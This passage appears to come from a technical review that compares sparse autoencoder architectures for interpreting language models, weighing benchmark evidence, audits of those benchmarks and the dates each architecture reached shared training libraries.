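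In June 2024 OpenAI compared TopK autoencoders with L1 autoencoders, gated autoencoders and autoencoders that used ProLU, Glen Taggart's thresholded activation function. With 32,768 latents each, TopK had a lower squared error than L1 and ProLU at equal L0, and did about as well as gated. With 131,072 latents on GPT-2 Small, TopK harmed the model's predictions less than any of the others. Its lead over L1 also grew with the number of latents, which mattered because OpenAI went on to train a TopK autoencoder on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations.

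*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* also hints that L1 users could have improved their results without retraining under a new rule. Training an L1 autoencoder with a weak penalty and imposing TopK or a fixed threshold afterwards sometimes worked better than reaching the same L0 with a stronger penalty. The main comparison did not include this step for L1, so it may slightly overstate L1's disadvantage, as may the comparison in the gated paper.

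The most useful test that month came from researchers who had invented neither the gated nor the TopK autoencoder. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly compared both with L1 autoencoders on Anthropic's models. Cunningham had helped introduce L1 autoencoders for language models, so he had no obvious reason to favor the newer architectures. Gated and TopK autoencoders performed similarly, and both had clearly lower squared error than L1 autoencoders at equal L0.

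The team had put more work into tuning L1, and their TopK version lacked OpenAI's auxiliary loss for dead latents, so they may well have understated the gain. Their gated version worked only after they let its auxiliary loss train the decoder, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues had found harmful. Cunningham and Conerly asked readers to treat these results like preliminary ones shared at a lab meeting.

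Even so, by the end of June 2024 three laboratories had measured the same advantage over L1 on different models. That was enough reason to switch from L1 for anyone who wanted better reconstruction at a given L0. Two of the three had also compared TopK with gated and found little difference in reconstruction, so these results gave no reason to prefer TopK.

### JumpReLU and BatchTopK against the other successors

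A month later, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who had introduced the gated autoencoder, published a rival to it called JumpReLU. They trained JumpReLU, gated and TopK autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on three layers of Gemma-2-9B, using 8 billion tokens for each. They left out L1 autoencoders, and they also left out ProLU because OpenAI had already found it worse than gated and TopK.

At the same L0, JumpReLU harmed the model's predictions less than gated SAEs did, and performed as well as TopK or slightly better. The comparison looks careful, because JumpReLU's developers trained gated SAEs with two different losses, one of them newer than the original, and gave TopK its auxiliary loss. They called JumpReLU a "mild improvement" and also credited it with using less compute per training step, since it doesn't need the second reconstruction that gated SAEs use or the sort that TopK uses.

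In December 2024, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda compared BatchTopK with TopK and JumpReLU, but not with gated or L1 SAEs, on a much smaller budget of 1 billion tokens. They tried four widths from 3,072 to 24,576 latents on GPT-2 Small, and a width of 16,384 on Gemma-2-2B. They found that BatchTopK generally beat TopK on both models, in squared error and in the effect on predictions. On GPT-2 Small it also beat JumpReLU on both measures at every L0 they tried.

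The results on Gemma-2-2B were more mixed. BatchTopK still had lower squared error than JumpReLU, but it preserved the model's predictions better only at an L0 of 16, not at 32 or 64. The short training may also have hurt JumpReLU's results, since its inventors had used eight times as many tokens. The experiment is decent evidence that BatchTopK improves on TopK, but much weaker evidence that it improves on JumpReLU.

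### What the interpretability tests could detect

Earlier in 2024, Anthropic had tried replacing the L1 penalty with one based on the tanh function. This improved both L0 and loss recovered, but the team dropped it because the latents were harder to interpret. The result showed researchers that better reconstruction could come with less interpretable latents, so most of the papers that followed included some test of interpretability.

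| Comparison | Architectures tested | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated paper, April 2024 | L1, gated | People rated 342 latents without knowing their source | Gated slightly ahead, possibly by chance |
| TopK paper, June 2024 | L1, TopK | Probes for 61 known concepts; explanations made of short token patterns | TopK ahead on most measures |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | L1, gated, TopK | Blind scores for 100 latents; automated scores for 200–250 per run | No clear difference |
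| JumpReLU paper, July 2024 | Gated, TopK, JumpReLU | 405 blind ratings; automated scores for 1,000 latents from each of 154 autoencoders | Similar, with small differences in the automated scores |
| BatchTopK paper, December 2024 | None | None | The authors expected latents like TopK's |

In the gated study, human raters answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether a latent was interpretable, scored as 2, 1 and 0. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The JumpReLU study had 135 ratings per architecture. Neither study found a serious loss of interpretability, which samples of this size would probably have revealed, but they could easily have missed a modest gain or loss.

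OpenAI found a larger difference with its automated explanations, which were short token patterns meant to predict when a latent fires. The patterns for TopK latents predicted more than 1.5 times as large a share of actual firings as those for L1 latents, and were only slightly more prone to false positives. OpenAI compared TopK only with L1 in this test, so the results don't show how TopK compares with gated autoencoders. The team also described its concept probes as "quite noisy".

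Raters mostly judged whether a latent's strongest activations had something in common. That can't reveal feature absorption, because a latent that fails to activate on "Lily" when it should will still look clear to someone who reads only the passages where it activates.

As a side effect, the new architectures tended to have more latents that fire very often, and a latent active on a tenth of all tokens is unlikely to stand for one specific concept. Anthropic found 360 latents that fired on more than one token in a thousand in an L1 autoencoder with an L0 of 38, and 4,998 in a gated one with an L0 of 37. In a TopK run with $k = 100$, dozens of latents fired on more than one token in ten, and the team couldn't make sense of most of them. At low L0, the frequent latents seemed to make sense.

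Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders on Gemma-2-9B also tended to have some latents that fired very often, though fewer than 0.06% of latents fired on more than a tenth of tokens. Gated autoencoders did better on this measure, with fewer of these very frequent latents than either.

None of the teams overstated what these tests showed. Cunningham and Conerly wanted to know whether an autoencoder helps people debug, steer or understand a model, and wrote that existing evaluations "don't get to the heart of what we care about". At the end of 2024, researchers moving away from the L1 penalty had good evidence that their reconstructions would improve and fair evidence that their latents would be no harder to interpret, but very little evidence on whether the latents would be more useful.

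### SAEBench and the tests beyond reconstruction

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues tried to fill this gap in *SAEBench* (2025). They trained more than 200 autoencoders with seven architectures: L1, gated, TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and P-annealing, a variant of L1 whose penalty changes during training. The autoencoders had roughly 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and were trained for Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, all on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. The L1 baseline followed Anthropic's updated recipe of April 2024 rather than an older version.

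The benchmark has eight evaluations:

- Loss recovered, as in the earlier papers.
- Automated interpretability. A language model describes a latent from examples, then predicts which new passages will activate it.
- Sparse probing, on 35 classification tasks such as a person's profession or the language of a text.
- Feature absorption, measured with latents for the first letter of a word.
- RAVEL, which tests whether editing latents can change one fact and leave related ones alone, for example moving Paris to Japan while its people go on speaking French.
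- Unlearning, which tests whether suppressing some latents removes dangerous biological knowledge and spares the rest.
- Spurious correlation removal. Researchers train a classifier on biased data, so that it confuses profession with gender, and then delete the latents for gender. The classifier should get better at recognising professions.
- Targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether deleting the latents for one class harms the detection of that class only.

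L1 did worse than the other architectures on five of the eight metrics: loss recovered, absorption, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. This was the first broad evidence for leaving L1 that did not rest mainly on reconstruction or on how readable the latents were. But L1 was about as good as the rest at unlearning, and with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200, it had the best scores for sparse probing with a single latent. The probing result is a small exception, because few researchers use so high an L0 and the probing scores all fell within a narrow range. Still, someone who wanted only to detect known concepts had less reason to switch than the reconstruction curves suggested.

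Matryoshka autoencoders were the clearest example of an architecture whose reconstruction rank did not match its results on the other tests. They came fifth of seven on reconstruction at an L0 below 100, but did best on sparse probing, absorption, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, especially at an L0 between 40 and 200.

The Matryoshka paper, also from March 2025, gives the clearest figures. Bussmann and colleagues compared their autoencoders with SAEBench's pretrained ones on Gemma-2-2B, using 65,536 latents and matching training settings. At an L0 of 40, Matryoshka explained 70% of the variance in the activations and BatchTopK 72%. The absorption score, where lower is better, was 0.05 for Matryoshka and 0.49 for BatchTopK. Matryoshka needed an average of one latent to represent a first letter, and BatchTopK needed three. Automated interpretability scores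 were about equal.

The absorption result mainly confirms that the design works as intended. The gains in removing spurious correlations and in targeted perturbation are more informative, because Matryoshka SAEs are not trained for them directly. But the advantage on spurious correlations disappeared on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this may be because such a small model represents professions and gender poorly. At an L0 above 200, Matryoshka was often no better than the other architectures.

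Reconstruction was a misleading measure in other ways too. Gated autoencoders recovered more of the loss than P-annealing ones but had more absorption. Widening the dictionary from 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved loss recovered for every architecture, but it also worsened absorption, though only slightly for Matryoshka. A researcher choosing the architecture and width with the best reconstruction would have picked a wide BatchTopK autoencoder, which did badly on absorption.

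Karvonen and colleagues also report that simpler methods beat every sparse autoencoder on several of the tasks. An autoencoder that outscores the others may therefore still be the wrong tool for the task.

### Whether any one successor was best

The comparisons disagree about the order of the newer architectures, even on reconstruction.

| Experiment | Run by the winner's inventors? | Model and tokens | Reconstruction at equal L0 |
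|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2024 | No | Anthropic's own models | Gated and TopK about equal |
| JumpReLU paper, July 2024 | Yes | Gemma-2-9B, 8 billion | JumpReLU equal to TopK or slightly ahead; gated behind JumpReLU |
| BatchTopK paper, December 2024 | Yes | Gemma-2-2B, 1 billion | BatchTopK ahead on squared error; JumpReLU not behind on predictions at an L0 of 32 or 64 |
| SAEBench, March 2025 (L0 below 100) | In part | Gemma-2-2B, 500 million | BatchTopK, then TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka |

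JumpReLU matched or beat TopK when trained on 8 billion tokens, but fell behind it in SAEBench, which used 500 million. Training length is a plausible explanation, though differences in the models and code may also have contributed. Karvonen and colleagues checked whether 500 million tokens were enough and found that many scores had made most of their gains by 50 million. However, they tested only TopK and L1 autoencoders, not JumpReLU, which has the greatest known need for long training. SAEBench is therefore a fair guide for researchers with small budgets, but its ranking may not hold for large laboratories that can train for longer.

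At an L0 between 100 and 500, a range many people use, most of the architectures reconstructed nearly equally well, and only L1 and P-annealing were clearly worse.

SAEBench was not fully independent either. Nanda, one of its authors, had also co-authored the gated, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka papers, and Adam Karvonen had worked on Matryoshka. These overlaps are a reason for some caution about Matryoshka's lead. However, Karvonen and two other SAEBench authors had invented P-annealing, which came next to last on reconstruction in the results they published.

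Shared code may have influenced which architectures the benchmark tested. Karvonen and Can Rager trained all the autoencoders by adapting the *dictionary_learning* library. Their paper also lists ProLU and three other recent proposals (Switch, Feature Choice and feature-aligned autoencoders), but the benchmark left out all four. Karvonen and colleagues do not give a reason, so missing code may have had nothing to do with it. But when a benchmark is built on a library, the architectures already in that library are the easiest to test, and those left out get no scores that could encourage researchers to adopt them.

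The published evidence can explain the move away from L1, but much less of the choice among gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK. Those four were similar enough in reconstruction and readability that researchers could choose among them for convenience. From March 2025, however, researchers who cared about absorption or isolating concepts had measured results that favored Matryoshka.

Later work has not settled the ranking. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) took published L1, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders, many of them from SAEBench, and replaced the fixed activation rule with a trainable ratio of two polynomials. This adds only 20 numbers to each autoencoder and takes at most about 25 minutes of extra training on a consumer graphics card. Reconstruction improved for all three kinds at the same L0. But Yin and colleagues compared each autoencoder with its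 own earlier version, so their results do not help rank the three kinds. They used reconstruction as the main test and sparse probing only to check that nothing had got worse, although SAEBench had found more than a year earlier that the two can diverge.

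## Audits of whether those experiments can rank architectures

A published comparison can justify choosing one architecture over another only if its tests can distinguish them. In May 2026 David Chanin, who maintains SAELens and co-authored SAEBench, published *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit of SAEBench. He examined automated interpretability, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal, targeted probe perturbation, the original sparse probing test (five datasets) and sae-probes, a sparse probing test added later (113 datasets). He left out feature absorption because it diagnoses one specific failure, and unlearning because it needs chat models.

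Researchers who chose an architecture in 2024 or 2025 did not have the audit's results, and people can find a noisy score as convincing as a reliable one. The audit is therefore useful for judging how good those researchers' evidence was, but much less useful for judging whether they acted on it.

### Five runs of each test on one autoencoder

Some steps in these tests are random. The automated interpretability test, for example, scores 1,000 randomly chosen latents. To measure how much this randomness affects the scores, Chanin ran each test five times with different random seeds on the same JumpReLU autoencoder, so any spread in the scores was noise. The autoencoder has about 65,000 latents and comes from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection.

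He then worked out how large a gap between two autoencoders has to be before chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. If one score has a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$. The usual multiplier for a 5% test is 1.96, but five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, which raises it to 2.78:

$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

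For sparse probing with one latent, $s$ was 0.009, so the smallest reliable gap was 0.035. Suppose a researcher runs this test once on each of two autoencoders and gets accuracies of 0.72 and 0.75. The gap of 0.03 is below the threshold, so the researcher can't conclude that the second autoencoder is better. With five latents, $s$ was 0.003 and the threshold was 0.012, so a gap of 0.03 would be reliable.

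The threshold also varies between autoencoders. On a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, $s$ for one-latent probing was 0.004. That gives a threshold of about 0.016, which a gap of 0.03 would clear. Repeating the test helps too. By the audit's formula, averaging three runs for each autoencoder lowers the threshold from 0.035 to about 0.02. (The paper gives a multiplier of 1.6 for this case, but its own formula gives 2.3.)

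Targeted probe perturbation was the noisiest test. At its standard setting, which deletes ten latents, the average score was 0.025, but two scores had to differ by about 0.04 for the difference to be reliable.

### Scores during training

Rerunning a test on the same autoencoder measures only the test's noise. Training the same architecture again produces a different autoencoder, which may score differently. For *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin therefore also trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and scored them at intervals.

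The first four autoencoders were deliberately very different: BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders, each with an L0 of 50 and of 100, trained on 1.5 billion tokens. A sensible score should improve during training, and most did. But spurious correlation removal scores got worse for both BatchTopK autoencoders at the standard setting of ten deleted latents, and targeted probe perturbation scores got worse for all four autoencoders at settings of 50 or more deleted latents.

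Chanin also compared the spread between the four autoencoders with the jitter from one checkpoint to the next. The spread was 14 times the jitter for squared error, five to seven times for sae-probes and 1.8 times for automated interpretability. For RAVEL's "cause" score, which measures whether an edit changes the intended fact, the two were about equal, so picking the best autoencoder from a single checkpoint would be close to guessing.

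A second set of autoencoders, made up of four Matryoshka variants, was much harder to tell apart. The variants differed only in how many group sizes, from one to four, each training step drew at random. Chanin trained each variant with three seeds and split the variation in every score into shares due to the variant, the seed and the checkpoint. If the variants were identical, the variant's share would exceed 20% less than 0.1% of the time.

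Only seven of the 34 scores passed that mark. Four were basic measures: squared error, explained variance, the cosine similarity between original and reconstruction, and the fraction of latents still alive. The other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL's "disentangle" score. In the original one-latent probing test, the variant accounted for 5% of the variation, and a different variant scored best on each of the three seeds.

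The effect on the language model's predictions, which several of the 2024 papers relied on, did not pass either. The variant's share was 12% or 16%, depending on the measure. This was more like a near miss, because the three seeds ranked the variants in similar orders and the method counts steady improvement during training as noise.

The seven-in-34 result applies to small changes within one architecture. BatchTopK and JumpReLU differ more than that, but Chanin did not include JumpReLU in either set, so the audit does not directly show how well SAEBench separates them.

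### Autoencoders with known features

A score can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing, so researchers need to test it on data whose true features are known. The benchmark *SynthSAEBench*, which Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso released in February 2026 as an extension of SAELens, provides such data. It generates artificial 768-dimensional activations by adding up feature directions from a list of 16,384. About 34 features are active in each sample, and some are far more common than others.

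Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees. A feature in a tree can fire only if its parent does, just as anything that is a golden retriever must also be a dog. Features with the same parent never fire together. Features also have weak random correlations with one another.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because they expect real language models also to have more features than an autoencoder has latents. They used L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds for each. One score measured how closely the decoder's directions matched those of the true features. Another, F1, measured how well each latent's firing predicted its feature's firing, with 1 being perfect.

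Matryoshka did best on both, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, although its reconstruction was poor. BatchTopK and JumpReLU had almost identical F1 scores at an L0 of 20 and 25, and they were also close in reconstruction and in matching the true directions. On a version of the data with deeper trees, L1 did poorly on every measure, while BatchTopK and JumpReLU again came between L1 and Matryoshka on latent quality. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test gated or plain TopK autoencoders.

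L1 matched the true directions better than any other architecture in one case, when features fired with widely varying strength. In the most extreme setting, the standard deviation was 10 and the average strength was 4 to 5. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they don't know why L1 did so well. All the architectures became worse at detecting when features fired, since a weak firing is hard to distinguish from interference. This is a weak reason to return to L1, but it shows that the ranking can depend on a property of the data that the designers had to choose.

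For the audit, Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on this data, covering five types (L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and one that uses a classical solver) at seven L0 values each, and built artificial versions of three SAEBench tests. Sparse probing scores tracked the autoencoders' match with the true directions fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on tasks whose features were common enough for the autoencoders to learn. The easiest tasks did little to separate the autoencoders. Nearly all scored above 0.99 on them, although their match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

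Targeted probe perturbation scores had almost no correlation with autoencoder quality at the standard setting. Spurious correlation removal scores had a correlation with quality of 0.65 when ten latents were deleted and −0.64 when 500 were deleted, so better autoencoders tended to score worse with 500 deletions. With ten deletions, a perfect autoencoder built from the true features still scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

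| Test | Smallest reliable gap, one run each | Score during training | Rank correlation with match to true directions | Separated the close variants? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.008 | Improved | Not tested | Yes |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.035 | Improved | 0.48 to 0.70 | No |
| RAVEL, "disentangle" score | 0.004 | Improved | Cannot be tested on synthetic data | Yes |
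| Automated interpretability | 0.016 | Improved | Cannot be tested on synthetic data | No |
| Spurious correlation removal, ten latents | 0.031 | Worsened for two of four autoencoders | 0.65 | No |
| Targeted probe perturbation, ten latents | 0.039 | Improved, but worsened with 50 or more | −0.03 | No |

In another check, Chanin shuffled the decoder columns of a real Gemma Scope autoencoder, so that each latent added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The scores for automated interpretability and both kinds of sparse probing stayed the same, within noise, because they depend only on when latents fire. But the RAVEL score dropped from 0.70 to 0.29.

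Chanin advises researchers to stop using spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. In SAEBench's original results, L1 trailed the others on five measures and Matryoshka led on five, and both sets of five included these two. Without them, Matryoshka still leads on sparse probing, RAVEL and absorption. Its absorption lead is very large, but the audit did not measure how noisy that score is.

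### Random baselines and TopK's lead

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the benchmarks in a different way, by comparing trained autoencoders with partly random ones. In one baseline the decoder's directions kept their random starting values throughout training. In another they could move, but only while their cosine similarity to the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. In a third the encoder's directions stayed random. These are the results for BatchTopK autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160:

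| Autoencoder | Explained variance | One-latent probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder close to random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders and that good scores therefore don't show that an autoencoder has found real features. "Match" is too strong, because in their significance tests the trained autoencoder was better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for RAVEL.

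The decoder baselines are also less damning than they look. Sparse probing uses only the encoder, which is still trained when the decoder is random. RAVEL does use the decoder, and the fully random decoder did much worse on it. The "soft-frozen" decoder was less restricted than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction orthogonal to that starting point. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the decoder had plenty of room to learn.

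Margins on one-latent probing were small, and they were even smaller between good architectures. Fully trained BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders scored 0.721 and 0.704, each with a standard deviation of about 0.03 over three seeds, so the test is too noisy to justify preferring either.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested the architectures on their own synthetic data, where TopK recovered far more features than the others. The data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active, and the autoencoders had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered three, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered about as few, although all three explained roughly 70% of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7–9%.

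This result does not contradict *SynthSAEBench*, which did not include TopK. The two studies do disagree about Matryoshka, which led in *SynthSAEBench* but had no advantage here. This may be because Matryoshka is designed for features that form a hierarchy, and Korznikov and colleagues made every feature fire independently, so there was no hierarchy to recover. Their equally common features also suited TopK, because most samples had between 15 and 25 active features, close to the 20 latents that TopK always keeps. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's result to this hard limit, which they think makes training less likely to settle on a wrong solution.

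But the data can't be the whole explanation, because they also ran their four architectures on the *SynthSAEBench* data. TopK again came first and Matryoshka last, whereas another team using the same data had put Matryoshka at the top. With an L0 of 20, the average similarity between true and learned directions was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka.

The remaining differences are in how the teams trained and scored the autoencoders. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted JumpReLU's starting threshold and bandwidth to suit synthetic data and gave Matryoshka an improved auxiliary loss. They kept L0 fairly near the true value of 34, while Korznikov and colleagues used 20 and 100. The two teams also measured the match with the true features differently. Neither paper shows which of these differences reversed the order. Any of them could also affect a comparison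 on a real language model, where nobody could check the result against the true features.

Korznikov and colleagues call TopK's lead an artifact of their simple set-up, because partly random TopK autoencoders did nearly as well as trained ones on Gemma-2-2B. But they also found that TopK kept its lead on the more complicated data, which fits poorly with that explanation. Whether TopK recovers more features in language models is still an open question.

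### How a wrong L0 distorts a comparison

Most of the published comparisons held L0 equal and treated better reconstruction as a sign of a better autoencoder. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026; first posted in 2025) shows that this method can favor the wrong dictionary when L0 is too low.

Their simplest example has two perpendicular features, each of strength 1, and an autoencoder that can use only one latent at a time. The first feature appears alone in 40% of samples, both appear together in another 40%, and the rest contain neither. A latent that points exactly along the first feature has no error when that feature is alone and an error of 1 when both are present, for an average of 0.4. A latent that mixes the two features in a ratio of 0.6 to 0.4 has errors of 0.31 and 0.08 in those cases, for an average of 0.15. Training therefore favors the mixed latent, although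 it represents neither feature correctly.

The same thing happened in a larger artificial model with 50 features, 11 of them active on average. At an L0 of 5, an autoencoder made from the true features had a squared error of 4.88, while a trained one whose latents all mixed several features had an error of 2.73. A plot of reconstruction against L0 would therefore have ranked the correct dictionary second. Setting L0 too high also caused mixing, but many latents stayed correct.

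Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated the right L0 for real models by measuring how much the decoder's directions overlap. Latents that have absorbed pieces of the same features point in more similar directions, and in the artificial models the overlap was smallest near the true L0. They put the right value for one layer of Gemma-2-2B at about 200 to 250, close to where sparse probing worked best. Most public autoencoders they found had an L0 below 100. The overlap curve is nearly flat over a wide range in some layers, so it is more useful for ruling out values that are too low than for finding the best one.

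Many published comparisons on Gemma-2-2B used values well below that estimate. Bussmann and colleagues went no higher than 64 when they compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU. If one architecture resists mixing features more than another, that resistance would lower its score in such tests. No one has shown that this happened in a particular published comparison, and if two architectures mix features to the same degree, their ranking would not change.

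The choice of L0 seems to affect the comparison between BatchTopK and JumpReLU. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained both on a billion tokens, using Anthropic's method for JumpReLU. The two architectures behaved alike at low L0, but JumpReLU was much better at sparse probing at high L0. They think this is probably because JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent. The near tie between the two may therefore be partly due to the low L0 values at which researchers usually compared them.

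### The limits of synthetic data and the differences that survive

*SynthSAEBench* uses synthetic data in which every feature is a single direction, and its designers had to guess how many features there are, how strongly they are correlated and how much hierarchy they form. Two thirds of the features are in trees, which probably helps Matryoshka SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower bound, since a method that fails under such favorable assumptions is unlikely to work on a real model. The benchmark therefore gives better grounds for rejecting methods that fail than for ranking those that do well.

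*SynthSAEBench* argues that its results carry over to language models, partly because BatchTopK and JumpReLU nearly tie both there and on synthetic data. But if the tests on language models are too noisy to separate similar architectures, we would expect a tie whether or not the two are equally good. The reasoning is also somewhat circular, because Chanin later used *SynthSAEBench* to judge the tests in SAEBench.

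The audit supports one defense of the published comparisons, which is that noise hides only small differences. The tests broadly agreed on the order of the four very different autoencoders, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, but showed almost no agreement on the four similar ones, where the average was 0.08.

L1's disadvantage in reconstruction is one of the large differences. The results of Korznikov and colleagues imply that, at an L0 of 160, L1 explained about 79% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's activations, compared with 85% for BatchTopK and JumpReLU. Noise is not a plausible explanation, because retraining BatchTopK with a new seed changed its figure by only about a tenth of a percentage point, and three laboratories had found the same kind of gap in 2024.

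L1 autoencoders' latents may also be worse, but this is less certain. Neither of Chanin's training sets included an L1 autoencoder, so the audit does not show how well SAEBench's other tests separate L1 from its successors. Mixing features can also improve reconstruction, and an L0 of 160 is still below the estimated correct value for that layer.

BatchTopK and JumpReLU did equally well at reconstruction, each with an explained variance of 0.852. A researcher choosing between them for work at that L0 could reasonably have picked whichever was easier to train.

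## Release records: when each architecture reached the shared libraries

If available code drove the choice of architecture, researchers should have adopted each one mainly after a shared library could train it. Release records show some of these dates for SAELens and *dictionary_learning*, the two libraries that cover most of the architectures, but not how many people used the code.

The SAELens dates up to July 2025 combine two records. A package listing, piwheels' *sae-lens*, gives the release date of every version, and a security company's copy of the changelog, Safety's *Sae-lens*, gives the contents of many of them. SAELens' *Releases* (2025) gives both dates and contents for versions from October 2025.

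The dates for *dictionary_learning* are vaguer. Its developers released no numbered version until 12 February 2025, according to PyPI's *recent updates for dictionary-learning* (2025). The notes for that version, in dictionary_learning's *Releases* (2025), list many earlier changes without dates, so we know only that the library supported the newer architectures by that day.

The lags in brackets run from the first paper.

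| Architecture | First paper | Working code from its inventors? | Training in *dictionary_learning* | Training in SAELens | First large set of trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2023 | Yes | 2023 (same year) | 6 April 2024, first release (under a year) | Pythia-70M, 2023 |
| Gated | April 2024 | Pseudocode only | By 12 February 2025 (10 months or less) | By 19 November 2024, exact release unknown (7 months or less) | SAEBench, by January 2025 |
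| TopK | June 2024 | Yes | By 12 February 2025 (8 months or less) | 19 November 2024, version 4.4.0 (5 months) | OpenAI's for GPT-2 Small, by 31 July 2024 |
| JumpReLU | July 2024 | Pseudocode only | By 12 February 2025 (7 months or less) | 3 November 2024, version 4.1.0 (3.5 months) | Gemma Scope, by 5 August 2024 |
| BatchTopK | 9 December 2024, after a forum post | Yes | By 12 February 2025 (2 months or less) | By 19 July 2025, exact release unknown (7 months) | SAEBench, by January 2025 |
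| Matryoshka | March 2025 | Yes | By 12 February 2025 (before the paper) | 13 October 2025, version 6.15.0 (7 months) | SAEBench, January 2025 |

Two of the SAELens dates are inferences. In an early training guide, Decode Research offered gated autoencoders and said TopK training was coming soon, so gated support must be older than version 4.4.0. The SAELens guide to version 6, released on 14 July 2025, lists the settings for gated, JumpReLU and TopK training but not for BatchTopK. Five days later, the training guide had a section on BatchTopK.

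### Coding effort and the order of arrival

Although TopK autoencoders are much easier to implement than JumpReLU ones, SAELens could train JumpReLU 16 days before it could train TopK. It added support for BatchTopK, a small change to TopK, eight months later.

So the amount of programming doesn't explain the order in which the architectures arrived. Somebody has to want an architecture enough to write the code, and the maintainers have to find time to check it. A large rewrite, version 6, may also have delayed BatchTopK. Its first trial release came out on 26 April 2025 and the finished version in mid-July. One aim was to give each architecture its own class with its own options, which makes new ones easier to add. BatchTopK arrived within days of the rewrite and Matryoshka three months later. This timing is consistent with the maintainers waiting for the rewrite before adding BatchTopK,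 though they have not said that they did.

These lags are also a poor measure of how long a determined researcher had to wait. Anyone who wanted TopK in the summer of 2024 could use OpenAI's code. Anthropic tested both gated and TopK autoencoders that June, five months before SAELens could train TopK ones. Large laboratories write their own training code, so if shared libraries influenced anyone's choice, they probably influenced students and small groups.

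A release date can also suggest that code was ready earlier than it was. Nine days after adding JumpReLU training, the SAELens developers had to fix how the library encoded, saved and loaded these autoencoders, as Safety's *Sae-lens* shows. More importantly, version 6 raised the default bandwidth from 0.001 to 0.05 and the default starting threshold from 0.001 to 0.01 to make JumpReLU autoencoders "more responsive during training". The old values were Google DeepMind's. The developers of *dictionary_learning* also fixed JumpReLU training at least twice before their first numbered release.

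For people who tried JumpReLU in SAELens and found that nothing seemed to happen, usable support arguably came in July 2025, a year after the paper. Some of the method's reputation for being difficult may therefore come from early library code and settings, though it is hard to say how much. The guide used the same words before and after the change to advise training on at least 2 billion tokens, and ideally 4 billion, so either the new settings didn't help enough or nobody revised the advice.

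### BatchTopK before and after library support

BatchTopK is the most useful case for telling whether researchers used an architecture before or after libraries supported it, because the two libraries added it at different times.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda first described the method in a forum post, *BatchTopK*, and shared their training code. They thought that others might find it useful and did not plan to investigate it much further at that point. The paper by Bussmann and colleagues followed on 9 December 2024. By January 2025, Karvonen and colleagues had included BatchTopK autoencoders in the set they released with SAEBench, and in March the Matryoshka paper used BatchTopK as its activation rule. SAELens could not train BatchTopK autoencoders until later.

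SAELens therefore can't have started the move to BatchTopK. Its maintainers seem to have added an architecture people were already using, and in July 2025 they introduced it in their guide as "a more modern version of the TopK SAE".

The same argument doesn't work for *dictionary_learning*. Karvonen and Rager trained the SAEBench autoencoders with an adapted version of that library, so its BatchTopK support may well be as old as the January set. According to the release notes, its developers were also working on BatchTopK thresholds before they added Matryoshka, which was also in the January set. As far as we can tell from the dates, the earliest documented use outside the original experiments therefore coincides with library support.

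Those early users were also unusual, since they included Nanda, a co-inventor of BatchTopK, and Karvonen, a developer of the library. People this close to the method would have used it whether or not a library offered it. Showing that ready code mattered would require evidence that outsiders adopted BatchTopK at a higher rate after February 2025 than before, and no such figures seem to exist.

Both libraries could train JumpReLU by February 2025, but it still didn't catch on among people who train their own autoencoders. So *dictionary_learning* must have done more for BatchTopK than make the code available.

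### The recommended default and the example scripts

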